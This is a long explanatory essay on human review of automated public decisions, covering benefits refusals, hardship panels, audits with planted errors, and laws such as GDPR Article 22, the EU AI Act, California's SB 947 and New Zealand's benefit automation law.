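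|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every case | 10,000 | 3,333 | 200 |
| Review of every refusal | 2,000 | 667 | 200 |
| Review on request | 200 | 67 | 20 |

Full sign-off takes an extra 2,667 hours, all spent on applications that the software would have approved. Caseworkers might find some wrongful grants in that time, but no more wrongful refusals. If the agency requires full sign-off but has only 667 hours, caseworkers get 4 minutes per case. They would see all 200 wrongful refusals but wouldn't have enough time to call anyone.

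Review on request takes about 3.3 hours for each wrongful refusal that reaches a caseworker, the same as reviewing every refusal. Its total is only 67 hours because 180 wrongly refused people never reach a caseworker.

In practice, people with good cases are probably more likely to object. If wrongly refused claimants were three times as likely as the others to ask for a review, the same 200 requests would include 50 wrongful refusals instead of 20, but 150 wrongly refused people would still get no review. The gain also depends on how often the caseworker reverses wrongful and correct refusals, as in the earlier formula.

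An agency could make objecting easier by contacting people itself. In The Regulatory Review's *Empathy in an Automated State*, Coglianese suggests that automation could free officials from drudgery to become "empathy workers", who would listen to people affected by important decisions. Calling each of the 2,000 refused claimants for five minutes would take these workers about 167 hours. Adding the 67 hours of reviews brings the total to roughly a third of the time needed to review every refusal.

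The calls would presumably lead to more requests, so the cost would be higher. The calls would help only if the worker could reopen a case or pass it to someone who could. The agency should also keep paying existing claimants until it decides on their objections.

### The person decides first

A caseworker can instead reach her decision before the software gives an answer. She reads the file, speaks to the claimant if necessary, and records what she would do and why. The software then compares her decision with the rules and with similar past cases. If it finds a discrepancy, she or a colleague reviews the case again.

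Asking officials for their judgement before they see the software's output is most useful when they hear something the records lack, as Allegheny's hotline workers did from callers. It also gives the agency a record of what its staff thought before the software could influence them.

Having a person decide first and software check her decisions saves no time, however. She still has to decide all 10,000 cases, which takes 3,333 hours, and if the software disputes a tenth of her decisions, reviewing those again for 20 minutes each adds another 333 hours. A welfare office is unlikely to pay for that, but it could use the design for the few decisions that would end a family's whole income.

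A caseworker who records a view first may still change it, as Anthropic's experiment with analysts showed. An agency could give disputed cases to a colleague who sees both answers without knowing which one came from the software. None of the studies described so far tested this.

The check is also likely to flag deliberate leniency as an error. Software that compares decisions with the rules will send the same alert when a caseworker misreads a bank statement as when she makes an exception for a funeral. After enough alerts, she may stop making exceptions. The agency can reduce this risk by letting her mark an exception as intentional and record a reason, which the software can use to search for similar cases.

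### A hardship panel

If the rules give a caseworker no discretion, she can't correct an unjust refusal that follows them, however long she spends on the file. A hardship panel, a small group separate from the caseworkers, has the legal power to depart from the rules. Caseworkers, claimants and advisers can send it cases. The panel reads any new evidence, hears from the claimant and decides. If it makes an exception, it gives a reason that would apply to anyone in the same position, as Aristotle's account of equity requires.

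If the Dutch parliament had given such a panel the power to accept proportionate repayment, the panel could have spared some families from repaying the full amount, even while the highest administrative court held to its strict reading of the law.

Panel members are also free of some pressures that make caseworkers cautious. They have no daily quota of files, and making exceptions is part of their job, so an auditor has less reason to treat an exception as an error. But a panel that sees only moving stories may lose its sense of what an ordinary case looks like. Adding a few similar files that nobody had referred would help members compare the claimant with others who had the same problem but said less about it.

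A panel cannot handle large numbers of hardship cases. If three members spend an hour on each case, they can hear only 222 cases in the 667 person-hours that would cover all 2,000 refusals. Tens of thousands of Dutch parents would have overwhelmed a panel. Claimants with advisers would probably reach it first, and many others would never learn that it existed.

A successful panel can even help a bad rule survive. If it pays every funeral case it hears, ministers can cite the panel whenever someone criticises the definition of income, while bereaved people who never apply to it go on losing their benefit. This is a good reason to share Ranchordás's dislike of regular exceptions. A panel that has granted the same exception several times should have to report it to the rule-makers, who should have to respond.

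### People set the rules and weights

People can also set the rules and leave individual cases entirely to the software. They define income, choose the limits and decide how much each kind of need should count, and the software applies those choices to everyone. For a common hardship, such as losing benefit because of funeral gifts, a better rule reaches more people, including claimants who never appeal, than any kind of review does. But nobody meets a claimant afterwards and notices what the rule left out.

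*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a way to bring people's moral judgement into the weights used to ration humanitarian aid. Participants work through 27 dilemmas in which the budget is too small to help everyone. They read a name and a few sentences about each possible recipient. From their choices, a model estimates how much weight they give to seven ethical criteria. It also estimates how much they favour people like themselves, but the version meant for real decisions leaves that preference out.

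The software would then score each household, predict the effects of different aid packages and build a queue of cases that fits the budget. People would set the weights, and they would also judge the cases in the queue and could veto any of them. The proposal's governing rule is that the system may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own.

Nowak validated the model on synthetic data. A program generated 5.6 million sessions from moral preferences that Nowak had set, and the model recovered the exact order of the seven criteria. This shows that the method can find preferences of the kind it assumes, but it isn't evidence of what real people think. The only real sessions were 46 trial runs by 12 people before the launch, and Nowak did not train the model on them.

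A system can leave people without help even if it rejects nobody, as a test of the queue showed. The software had $12 million for 400,000 simulated households and chose aid packages for 109,650 of the 272,508 that could not cover their basic needs. It chose only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores. The other 616 were in slightly greater need than the 384, but their basic needs cost about 55 per cent more, mostly because they were larger households.

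The software ranks packages by how much need they remove per dollar. It measures need per household, so closing half the gap for eight people scores the same as closing half the gap for two. Under the proposal's cost formula, help that costs $100 for a couple costs about $325 for eight adults, excluding administration. The software would therefore help three couples before one household of eight, reaching six people for $300 instead of eight for about $325.

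The 616 households were not in the queue when the money ran out. None of them received a rejection, and a reviewer who reads only the queue would not know about them. The people who set the weights could not have prevented this by caring more about large families, because none of the seven criteria counts how many people live in a household. Nowak acknowledges the problem and says that a programme that found it unacceptable would need an explicit equity constraint. Reviewers would also need to see some of the households just outside the queue and have the power to move them in, as well as to veto others.

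### Combining the designs

Suppose 60 of the benefits agency's 200 wrongful refusals involve gifts of funeral money. If the agency excludes these gifts from income and asks about them on the application form, the software can approve those 60 claims. Caseworkers then need 647 hours to review the remaining 1,940 refusals at 20 minutes each. The 20 hours they save would be enough for six panel hearings.

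A means-tested benefit should probably start with changes to the rule, then add caseworker review, and then a panel. Changing the rule helps people no reviewer would have met, and it gives caseworkers more time for refusals that depend on individual facts. The panel can then deal with hardship that nobody foresaw. Claimants still need a right to ask for another look, because caseworkers will miss things, but an agency that relies on requests alone depends on the people least able to pursue its mistakes to find most of them.

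In bail and child protection, by contrast, an official should form her own view of every case before she sees the software's score. The score can then give her a reason to look again. Better rules can't settle whether a particular child is in danger, and no later payment makes up for 83 days in jail or for needlessly separating a child from her family.

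## What does a reviewer need, and how can real review be tested?

An agency may send a caseworker the right files at the right moment and still get poor decisions, because she has no time to ring anyone or no power to change the result. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the view that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a reviewer is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

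### The four conditions in the funeral case

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The bereaved woman's caseworker has it if she can reverse the refusal or pass the file to a panel that can, but not if her manager cancels every exception she makes. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to change something "pseudo-options".

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. The caseworker must find out that the deposits paid for a funeral and know whether the rules let her disregard them, but she doesn't need to understand every line of the program.

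A reviewer has self-control if she can choose any course open to her and carry it through. A caseworker may lack it on her hundredth file of the day, when she reads the word "funeral" in a reference line but fails to take it in. Self-control depends on more than willpower. Sterz and colleagues also consider it lacking when a job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the harm while giving fair weight to other people's interests. A caseworker who only wants to clear her queue does not meet this condition, and neither does one who would pay anyone who cried on the phone.

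Sterz and colleagues regard the first three conditions as enough for moral responsibility. A caseworker who could have helped the woman, knew it and didn't care was therefore responsible for the refusal but not effective. *Keeping an Eye on AI* instead assesses oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. An agency needs both approaches. Managers can use the four conditions to decide what to provide, but a well-equipped reviewer can still judge badly, as many of the bail judges did.

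### Time, facts and contact

Suppose three-quarters of refusals take 5 minutes to confirm, and the rest take 65 minutes because they need a telephone call and new documents. The average is 20 minutes. A manager would be right to budget 20 minutes per file when planning the total workload, but enforcing that average as a limit on each file would rule out every call.

The caseworker also needs a working phone number for the claimant, an interpreter if necessary, and permission to delay the refusal until the claimant has had a chance to answer. The file must have room for facts the software never used, such as an invoice or a note from a welfare adviser.

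Knowing where the software tends to go wrong helps a reviewer decide which files to check more closely. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline marks. These were small workshops about what people wanted, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

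The EDPS recommends training reviewers on real failures of the system, because research suggests that seeing failures during training can reduce automation bias. It also recommends giving reviewers criteria for a good decision when there is no objectively right answer. A caseworker told only to "consider hardship" has little guidance.

### Permission to disagree

A reviewer with formal authority to override a system may be unable to use it in practice. The EDPS reports that advisers could formally override Poland's system for sorting job seekers, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An agency should therefore put in writing which rules a caseworker may depart from, on what grounds, and who can decide cases beyond her authority.

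Paperwork can also discourage overrides. Sterz and colleagues warn that reviewers who must file a report after every override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can justify changing it. Requiring a short reason for every decision, including agreement, would remove the extra paperwork for overriding. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding should not harm a reviewer's career when there is a throughput target. The caseworker who waits for an undertaker's invoice should get credit for finishing the review and should not be marked down for taking longer.

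Reviewers' intentions also depend on such arrangements. According to the EDPS, many Robodebt staff processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where a manager must pick the best candidates and also watch for unfairness in the tool that ranks them. A caseworker with a savings target has that conflict on every file. The ICO's *Human review*, a checklist for auditing AI systems, asks for reviewers who are independent and can influence senior managers.

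Staff who read about bereavement and illness all day also need support. The EDPS cites as a warning social media moderators, who judge violent and abusive material within seconds, often without counselling. Benefits files are rarely as graphic, but an agency could still offer counselling, rotate staff off the hardest cases and give them time to talk to colleagues, which participants in Faas's workshops also wanted. It could also tell caseworkers what happened to the people they helped. None of these sources measured whether such support improves decisions.

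### Recording a view first

Much of the case for making reviewers think before they see a recommendation comes from the experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. Its 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: deciding before seeing the suggestion, waiting 30 seconds for it, or having to click to get it.

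| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs meant to prompt thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs reduced the share of participants who followed a wrong suggestion from 64 to 48 per cent, but participants using them still did much worse on those questions than participants without AI. The designs also didn't significantly improve accuracy overall, so they presumably reduced it somewhat when the AI was right. In a benefits office, that could still be worthwhile if the extra errors caught were wrongful refusals.

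Having people decide first did not work significantly better than having them wait or click. The experiment therefore supports slowing people down more than it supports any particular way of doing so. People who enjoy mental effort gained more than people who don't.

According to the paper's abstract, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. They rated those three designs as more complex, but their average liking and trust were not significantly lower. The stronger evidence is correlational. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. An agency that chooses software by asking staff which version they prefer could easily choose the one that lets the most errors through.

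In a later test, *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos on their own and then saw an AI system's ratings, in which the researchers had planted errors. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. They revised their own ratings about as often after seeing a correct AI rating (17 per cent) as after seeing a wrong one (21 per cent). The test didn't measure how well experts would do if they saw the AI's ratings first.

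Even if recording a caseworker's first view doesn't improve the decision, it lets an auditor see how often caseworkers abandoned a correct view because the software disagreed. Caseworkers can defeat this check by entering whatever they expect the software to recommend, so the form should also ask for a fact from the file.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to give her files that the auditor knows are wrong. Airports test screeners in a similar way with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The software inserts a fictional weapon into an X-ray image at unpredictable moments and immediately shows the screener whether she caught it. The ICO similarly suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

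A benefits agency could write 50 fictional refusals, each with a mistake in it, and mix them into a caseworker's ordinary work. If she catches 20, her estimated catch rate is 40 per cent, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 54 per cent. The test is therefore more useful for assessing an office than one person. The auditor must also count how many correct refusals the caseworker reverses, because she could get a perfect score by reversing everything.

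The fictional claimants need telephone numbers, with someone to answer them. Otherwise the test favours caseworkers who decide from the screen over those who ring people. The agency must also remove the fictional files before it sends any letters.

Staff may learn to recognise the fake files, perhaps because the claimants have no earlier correspondence, and warn each other. The auditor may also plant only mistakes that are easy to invent. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and asked AI systems to find them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information. People may do better, but a missing fact is probably harder for anyone to spot than a wrong one. An auditor should therefore include files that look complete but omit an important fact, such as a funeral.

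Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to compare planted errors with real ones. He had software testing in mind, but the calculation would work for caseworkers:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{share of the software's own errors that the reviewer misses}}{\text{share of planted errors that the reviewer misses}}$$

If a caseworker misses 60 per cent of the software's wrongful refusals but only 30 per cent of the planted ones, $\rho$ is 2. She may be missing the same things as the software, or the planted errors may be easier to spot. In either case, her score on the planted files overstates how well she catches the software's errors.

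### Reading the same file twice

Somebody has to re-examine real cases to find the software's own errors. The EDPS distinguishes a second reader who checks the first reader's decision from two readers who work separately, without knowing each other's answers. Separate reading is better for an audit, because a second reader who sees a colleague's decision may defer to it. The second reader shouldn't see the software's recommendation either.

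The sample should include cases that the software never sent to a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent those reviewers are. Sampling also has drawbacks for claimants, since the audit usually happens after the decision and people outside the sample get nothing from it.

Two competent people may still disagree. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions by clinical AI systems. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

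$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often two raters agreed and $P_e$ is how often they would have agreed by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. All 50 decisions came from a set already classed as errors, and kappa tends to be low when most cases are alike. Even so, a second opinion is a weak standard for a question of values.

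High agreement between caseworkers can also be misleading. Two caseworkers who read the same bank statement and never ring the claimant will both uphold the decision to refuse her claim. An auditor therefore has to contact some of the claimants in the sample and collect new evidence.

### Minutes and reversals

Review time is easy to measure, and a very short time can prove that nobody read a file. Above that minimum, it is much weaker evidence of whether the review was real. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check claims against debtors before a court rules without hearing from them. Reviewers with the software spent over 25 per cent less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. A caseworker may therefore get faster because she has better tools, while a sudden increase in her review times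 may only mean that she has learned to leave files open while she does something else.

An auditor can't judge skill from a reversal rate alone, as the example of the 40 reversals showed. With $e$ again the share of refusals that are wrong, $d$ the caseworker's catch rate and $f$ her rate of mistaken reversals, her reversal rate is

$$r = e \cdot d + (1-e) \cdot f$$

Caseworker A in the table is the one from the earlier review queue, with 200 wrong refusals among 2,000. Caseworker B has the same queue and the same $r$, but far more skill:

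| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals reversed | 170 | 170 |
| Reversed correctly | 80 | 160 |
| Reversed by mistake | 90 | 10 |
| Wrongful refusals left in place | 120 | 40 |

An auditor can tell the two caseworkers apart by re-examining some of the refusals each upheld and some that each reversed. Among 200 upheld refusals from each caseworker, the auditor should find about 13 wrongful ones for A and 4 for B. More than half of A's reversals would also be mistakes. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the system's recommendations 95 per cent of the time. Without a similar check of the cases, nobody can tell how often the police were right to do so.

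If managers set a target for reversals, caseworkers can meet it by reversing the easiest decisions, whether or not those decisions were wrong. A target for few reversals is worse, because caseworkers can meet it without opening any files.

Comparing caseworkers is fair only if they get similar files, which usually means assigning cases at random. Even then, some of the variation in their reversal rates is due to chance. If every caseworker reviewed 200 refusals and had the same long-run reversal rate of 8.5 per cent, about 95 per cent of them would reverse between 9 and 25 refusals. Wider variation is a reason to look more closely at the files. Very little variation may mean that everyone is approving whatever the software recommends.

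### Reasons for agreeing

Agencies often ask for reasons only when a reviewer departs from a recommendation. This can hide disparities in how reviewers treat people, as Lumbroso (2026) shows in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, using a study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac. Judges saw a ticked box when a risk tool recommended a nonviolent offender for a punishment other than custody. The state asked for written reasons when a sentence fell outside its guidelines, but a judge could follow or ignore the box and stay within them. At the same risk score, judges gave Black defendants sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than they gave white defendants. No judge had to explain those choices, and the disparity became visible only when researchers analysed many cases together.

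Lumbroso accepts that mandatory reasons might not have reduced the gap, because people can write a respectable reason for a decision they made on other grounds. He therefore proposes that every decision record also state what would have changed it. A caseworker who upholds the bereaved woman's refusal might write, "I would have reversed this if the money had gone on funeral costs." An auditor who finds the payment to the undertaker in the same bank statement knows that the caseworker didn't check it.

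Writing one such sentence might take 30 seconds, or about 17 hours for 2,000 refusals. Staff will soon paste the same sentence into every file unless someone checks. Lumbroso warns that any such form becomes an empty routine if nobody tests the answers. He also cites research that distinguishes people who know before deciding that they must justify their decision to readers whose views they don't know from people who must defend a decision they have already made. An agency could apply this by telling caseworkers at the start that an unnamed colleague will read some of their reasons.

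### Why mercy is hard to audit

All these tests work best when a case has a right answer. An auditor can plant an addition error and see whether the caseworker corrects it, but he can't score her in the same way on whether a grieving son deserved more time to return a form. If a second reader disagrees with her, one of them may be wrong, or they may hold different values. Exceptions are also rare, so an auditor has only a few from each caseworker to examine.

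Consistency is easier to test. The agency could give half its caseworkers a fictional funeral file with a warm letter from the claimant, and the other half the same file with a curt letter. The agency doesn't need to know whether the claimant deserves an exception, because her manners shouldn't decide it either way. The same method revealed the war-crimes judges' response to a defendant's character. But the test needs many caseworkers. If 14 of 20 helped the polite claimant and 8 of 20 helped the curt one, the difference could still be due to chance, so the agency would have to repeat the test with other files.

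Publishing the reasons for exceptions, without names, would make favouritism riskier. Each published entry could state which rule the caseworker set aside, which facts mattered and what would have led her to refuse. Other claimants and their advisers could then ask for the same treatment. Dishonest applicants could copy a successful story, so the entry should also state what evidence the caseworker saw. In small communities, the entries would need careful editing because neighbours might recognise a family from its circumstances.

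The EDPS also describes Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight, which includes fixed terms or rotation for overseers and decisions by more than one person. On a hardship panel, rotation would make it harder for an adviser to cultivate a sympathetic member. Members could also write down their views separately before discussing a case. The EDPS cautions that such measures may fail where the organisation's norms are biased, because the next member will probably share those norms.

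Published reasons cover only the people who were granted an exception, so an auditor should also compare each exception with the most similar case that ended in refusal. He could remove names, outcomes and remarks about the claimants' manner, then ask a fresh reader which of the two deserved the exception. If readers choose the refused claimant as often as the other, the recorded facts don't explain the difference. The caseworker may have favoured someone, or heard something important on the telephone and not written it down. The auditor can ask her, and in the meantime the agency should reopen the refused claim.

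## What does the law count as a human decision?

If a caseworker approves every refusal that the benefits software proposes, the law may still treat those refusals as the software's decisions. Several laws class a decision as solely automated, rather than human, if it lacked meaningful human involvement. In Europe, the bereaved woman can often demand that a person reconsider a solely automated refusal, but if her refusal already counts as human, she has only the ordinary appeal.

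### Article 22 and the nominal reviewer

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards.

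An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would usually rely on an authorising law instead, so a claimant's safeguards depend largely on what her own legislature wrote into that law.

The word "solely" gives agencies an incentive to appoint nominal reviewers. If a person takes part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the agency needs neither an exception nor the safeguards that come with it. A reviewer working at the pace of Cigna's doctors could approve 2,000 refusals in 40 minutes, whereas a proper review would take 667 hours. If the faster review satisfied the law, an agency would have little reason to pay for the proper one.

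European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in guidelines they adopted in 2018. They warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. For the review to be more than a "token gesture", the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The worry is older than the GDPR. In 1978 France barred courts from basing any judgement of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality, but administrators could use such a profile as long as it was not the sole basis. The European Commission proposed a similar rule for the whole EU in the early 1990s. It feared a form of automation bias, in which officials would give too much weight to computer output because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character".

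### When the score is already the decision

Sometimes the software and the nominal reviewer belong to different organisations. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, sends lenders a score that predicts whether someone will repay. After a bank refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it supplied information and the lenders made the decisions.

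The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know the method.

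The ruling could affect a benefits agency that buys fraud scores from a contractor. If its caseworkers refuse nearly every claim above a certain score, the score itself may count as the decision. However, the Court did not define how "strongly" caseworkers must rely on a score for this to apply, and a high rate of agreement with the scores should not be enough on its own.

### Drivers who lost their accounts

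In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had examined the cases. A lower court had accepted that argument two years earlier.

The appeal judges were not persuaded, because Uber had not shown what qualifications the employees had and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers. The judges concluded that the human part of the process was little more than "a purely symbolic act". In a related ruling, they ordered another platform, Ola, to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

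Uber lost partly because it could not prove what its reviewers had done. An agency would be in a much better position if it recorded each caseworker's first view, the documents she opened and the calls she made. The judges also asked whether anyone had spoken to the drivers, which suggests that contact with the person can count as evidence of a real human decision.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over driver deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems had flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares. The authority also found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings.

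Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It says the suspensions were usually brief and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. But even a brief suspension can be serious for someone who lives on each week's earnings. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." The same is true of a family whose benefit stops while an agency makes enquiries.

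### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 22 gives rights to the person affected by a decision, while the EU AI Act of 2024 places duties on the companies that build AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Its rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, which include those used to assess eligibility for public benefits, select job applicants and judge creditworthiness.

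Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name and describes as a possible tendency to rely too much on the system, particularly when it makes recommendations to someone who decides. Awareness may not achieve much, though, if a caseworker has only 67 seconds per file.

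Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This covers much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. The article sets no minimum time per case, although a regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer without enough time lacks support. It also does not require reviewers to want to prevent harm, a motivation that Sterz and colleagues consider essential.

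The Act usually leaves the number of reviewers to the organisation. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. With some exemptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The software that refused the bereaved woman is probably outside the Act, because it only carried out rules written entirely by people, and the Act's preamble excludes such programs. Article 22 has no such exclusion and covers automated processing of any kind. An agency that replaced the old program with a language model would therefore take on new oversight duties under the Act, even though simple arithmetic like Robodebt's can do just as much harm.

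The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses discussed here, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for benefits, hiring and the other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

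### Britain's right of challenge

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The parallel rules for law enforcement, headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), now use the same definition. When an organisation assesses whether its reviewers' involvement is meaningful, it must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person.

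The new rules make it easier to automate decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can now automate most significant decisions if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and challenge the outcome, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so they would cover many disability claims.

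In theory, this gives organisations less reason than under Article 22 to appoint a nominal reviewer, because they no longer need one to make most automation lawful. But having a reviewer still spares them from notifying everyone affected and handling any challenges.

On 31 March, the ICO published draft guidance on the new rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* describes the test as active and genuine involvement by someone who has the authority to change the outcome and can influence it before it takes effect. If a caseworker reopens the bereaved woman's case after she complains, the agency has provided human intervention, but the original refusal was still automated because the caseworker got involved only after it took effect.

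By this test, HMRC's claim that it stopped child benefit without automated decision-making looks doubtful. Without the payroll check, staff appear to have done little more than suspend the payments. Those suspensions came before the new wording took effect, but regulators were already asking for more than token human involvement.

The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges that organisations have not applied the test consistently. More detailed rules are coming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to finalise the guidance in summer 2026, and a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected until 2027. The Information Commission, the new body that took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, will issue the code.

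### California and the corroborated dismissal

California's SB 947 covers only decisions to discipline or dismiss employees. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. If it relies primarily on the system's output, it must "direct a human to corroborate the decision" (statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

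Corroboration tests whether the output is true, not whether a worker deserves dismissal. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because he missed four shifts, and his manager confirms the absences in the attendance data. The worker was arranging his father's funeral, but the law does not require the manager to ask why he was away. If she already knows, she could call the output incomplete. Courts might read that word broadly enough to protect workers like him, but they could also decide that a correct count of missed shifts is complete.

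An earlier version of the bill, from June 2026, went further and would have required an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Legislators also removed workers' right to sue for damages, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, but the civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a serious investigation into one dismissal could easily cost an employer more.

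SB 947 is stricter about proof. Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. But the statute does not define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* expects litigation over what the phrase means. An employer could add a manager to the process and claim that it relied mainly on the manager's judgement. If a court accepted this, the employer would not need corroboration or have to send the worker the written notice that the law otherwise requires.

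The law also excludes many workers whom software manages most closely. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that a broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered independent contractors as well as hiring and promotion decisions. SB 947 may therefore not protect a driver like those in the Amsterdam case if California treats him as a contractor.

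### New Zealand and suspension for silence

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill, which became law on 4 June 2026, allows the Ministry of Social Development to approve an automated system for almost any benefit decision. The previous law allowed this only for certain matters. Parliament passed the bill under urgency in late May, without a select committee or public submissions. The ministry says it will not use generative AI, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026).

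The Ministry of Social Development's official disclosure statement, *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), defines an automated decision as one with "no substantial human involvement". A similar phrase in UK law determines when a person has a right to challenge a decision, whereas in New Zealand it mostly describes what the ministry may do. The ministry must follow a standard covering subjects such as human oversight, accuracy and bias, but it approves that standard itself after consulting the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commission. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the breadth of the ministry's power.

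Since 1 July the ministry has used the system to review payments to people who care for orphans and for children whose parents can't support them. The New Zealand Gazette's *Notice Under the Social Security Act 2018* (2026) sets out what the system may do. It continues the payments if a carer confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspends them if the carer does not respond by the deadline. If the carer reports a change, a member of staff looks at the case.

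This resembles grant-only automation, except that the software can also stop payments if the person doesn't reply. Failure to reply proved to be poor evidence of fraud in Michigan and of emigration in Britain. The ministry normally gives at least 20 working days' notice, and people can reply by telephone or post as well as online, which should prevent some mistakes. But a carer who has just taken in a grieving child may be too preoccupied to answer the ministry's letters, and her payments can stop without anyone having to consider why she hasn't replied.

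Similar reviews begin on 30 November for benefits that depend on medical evidence. Under New Zealand's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill*, as introduced, the ministry can give someone up to 40 more working days if they have a good reason for the delay. They must normally make contact before the deadline, with exceptions for people in hospital or residential care. An official can therefore be lenient with a sick person who calls in time, but someone at home who is too depressed to call will lose their payments.

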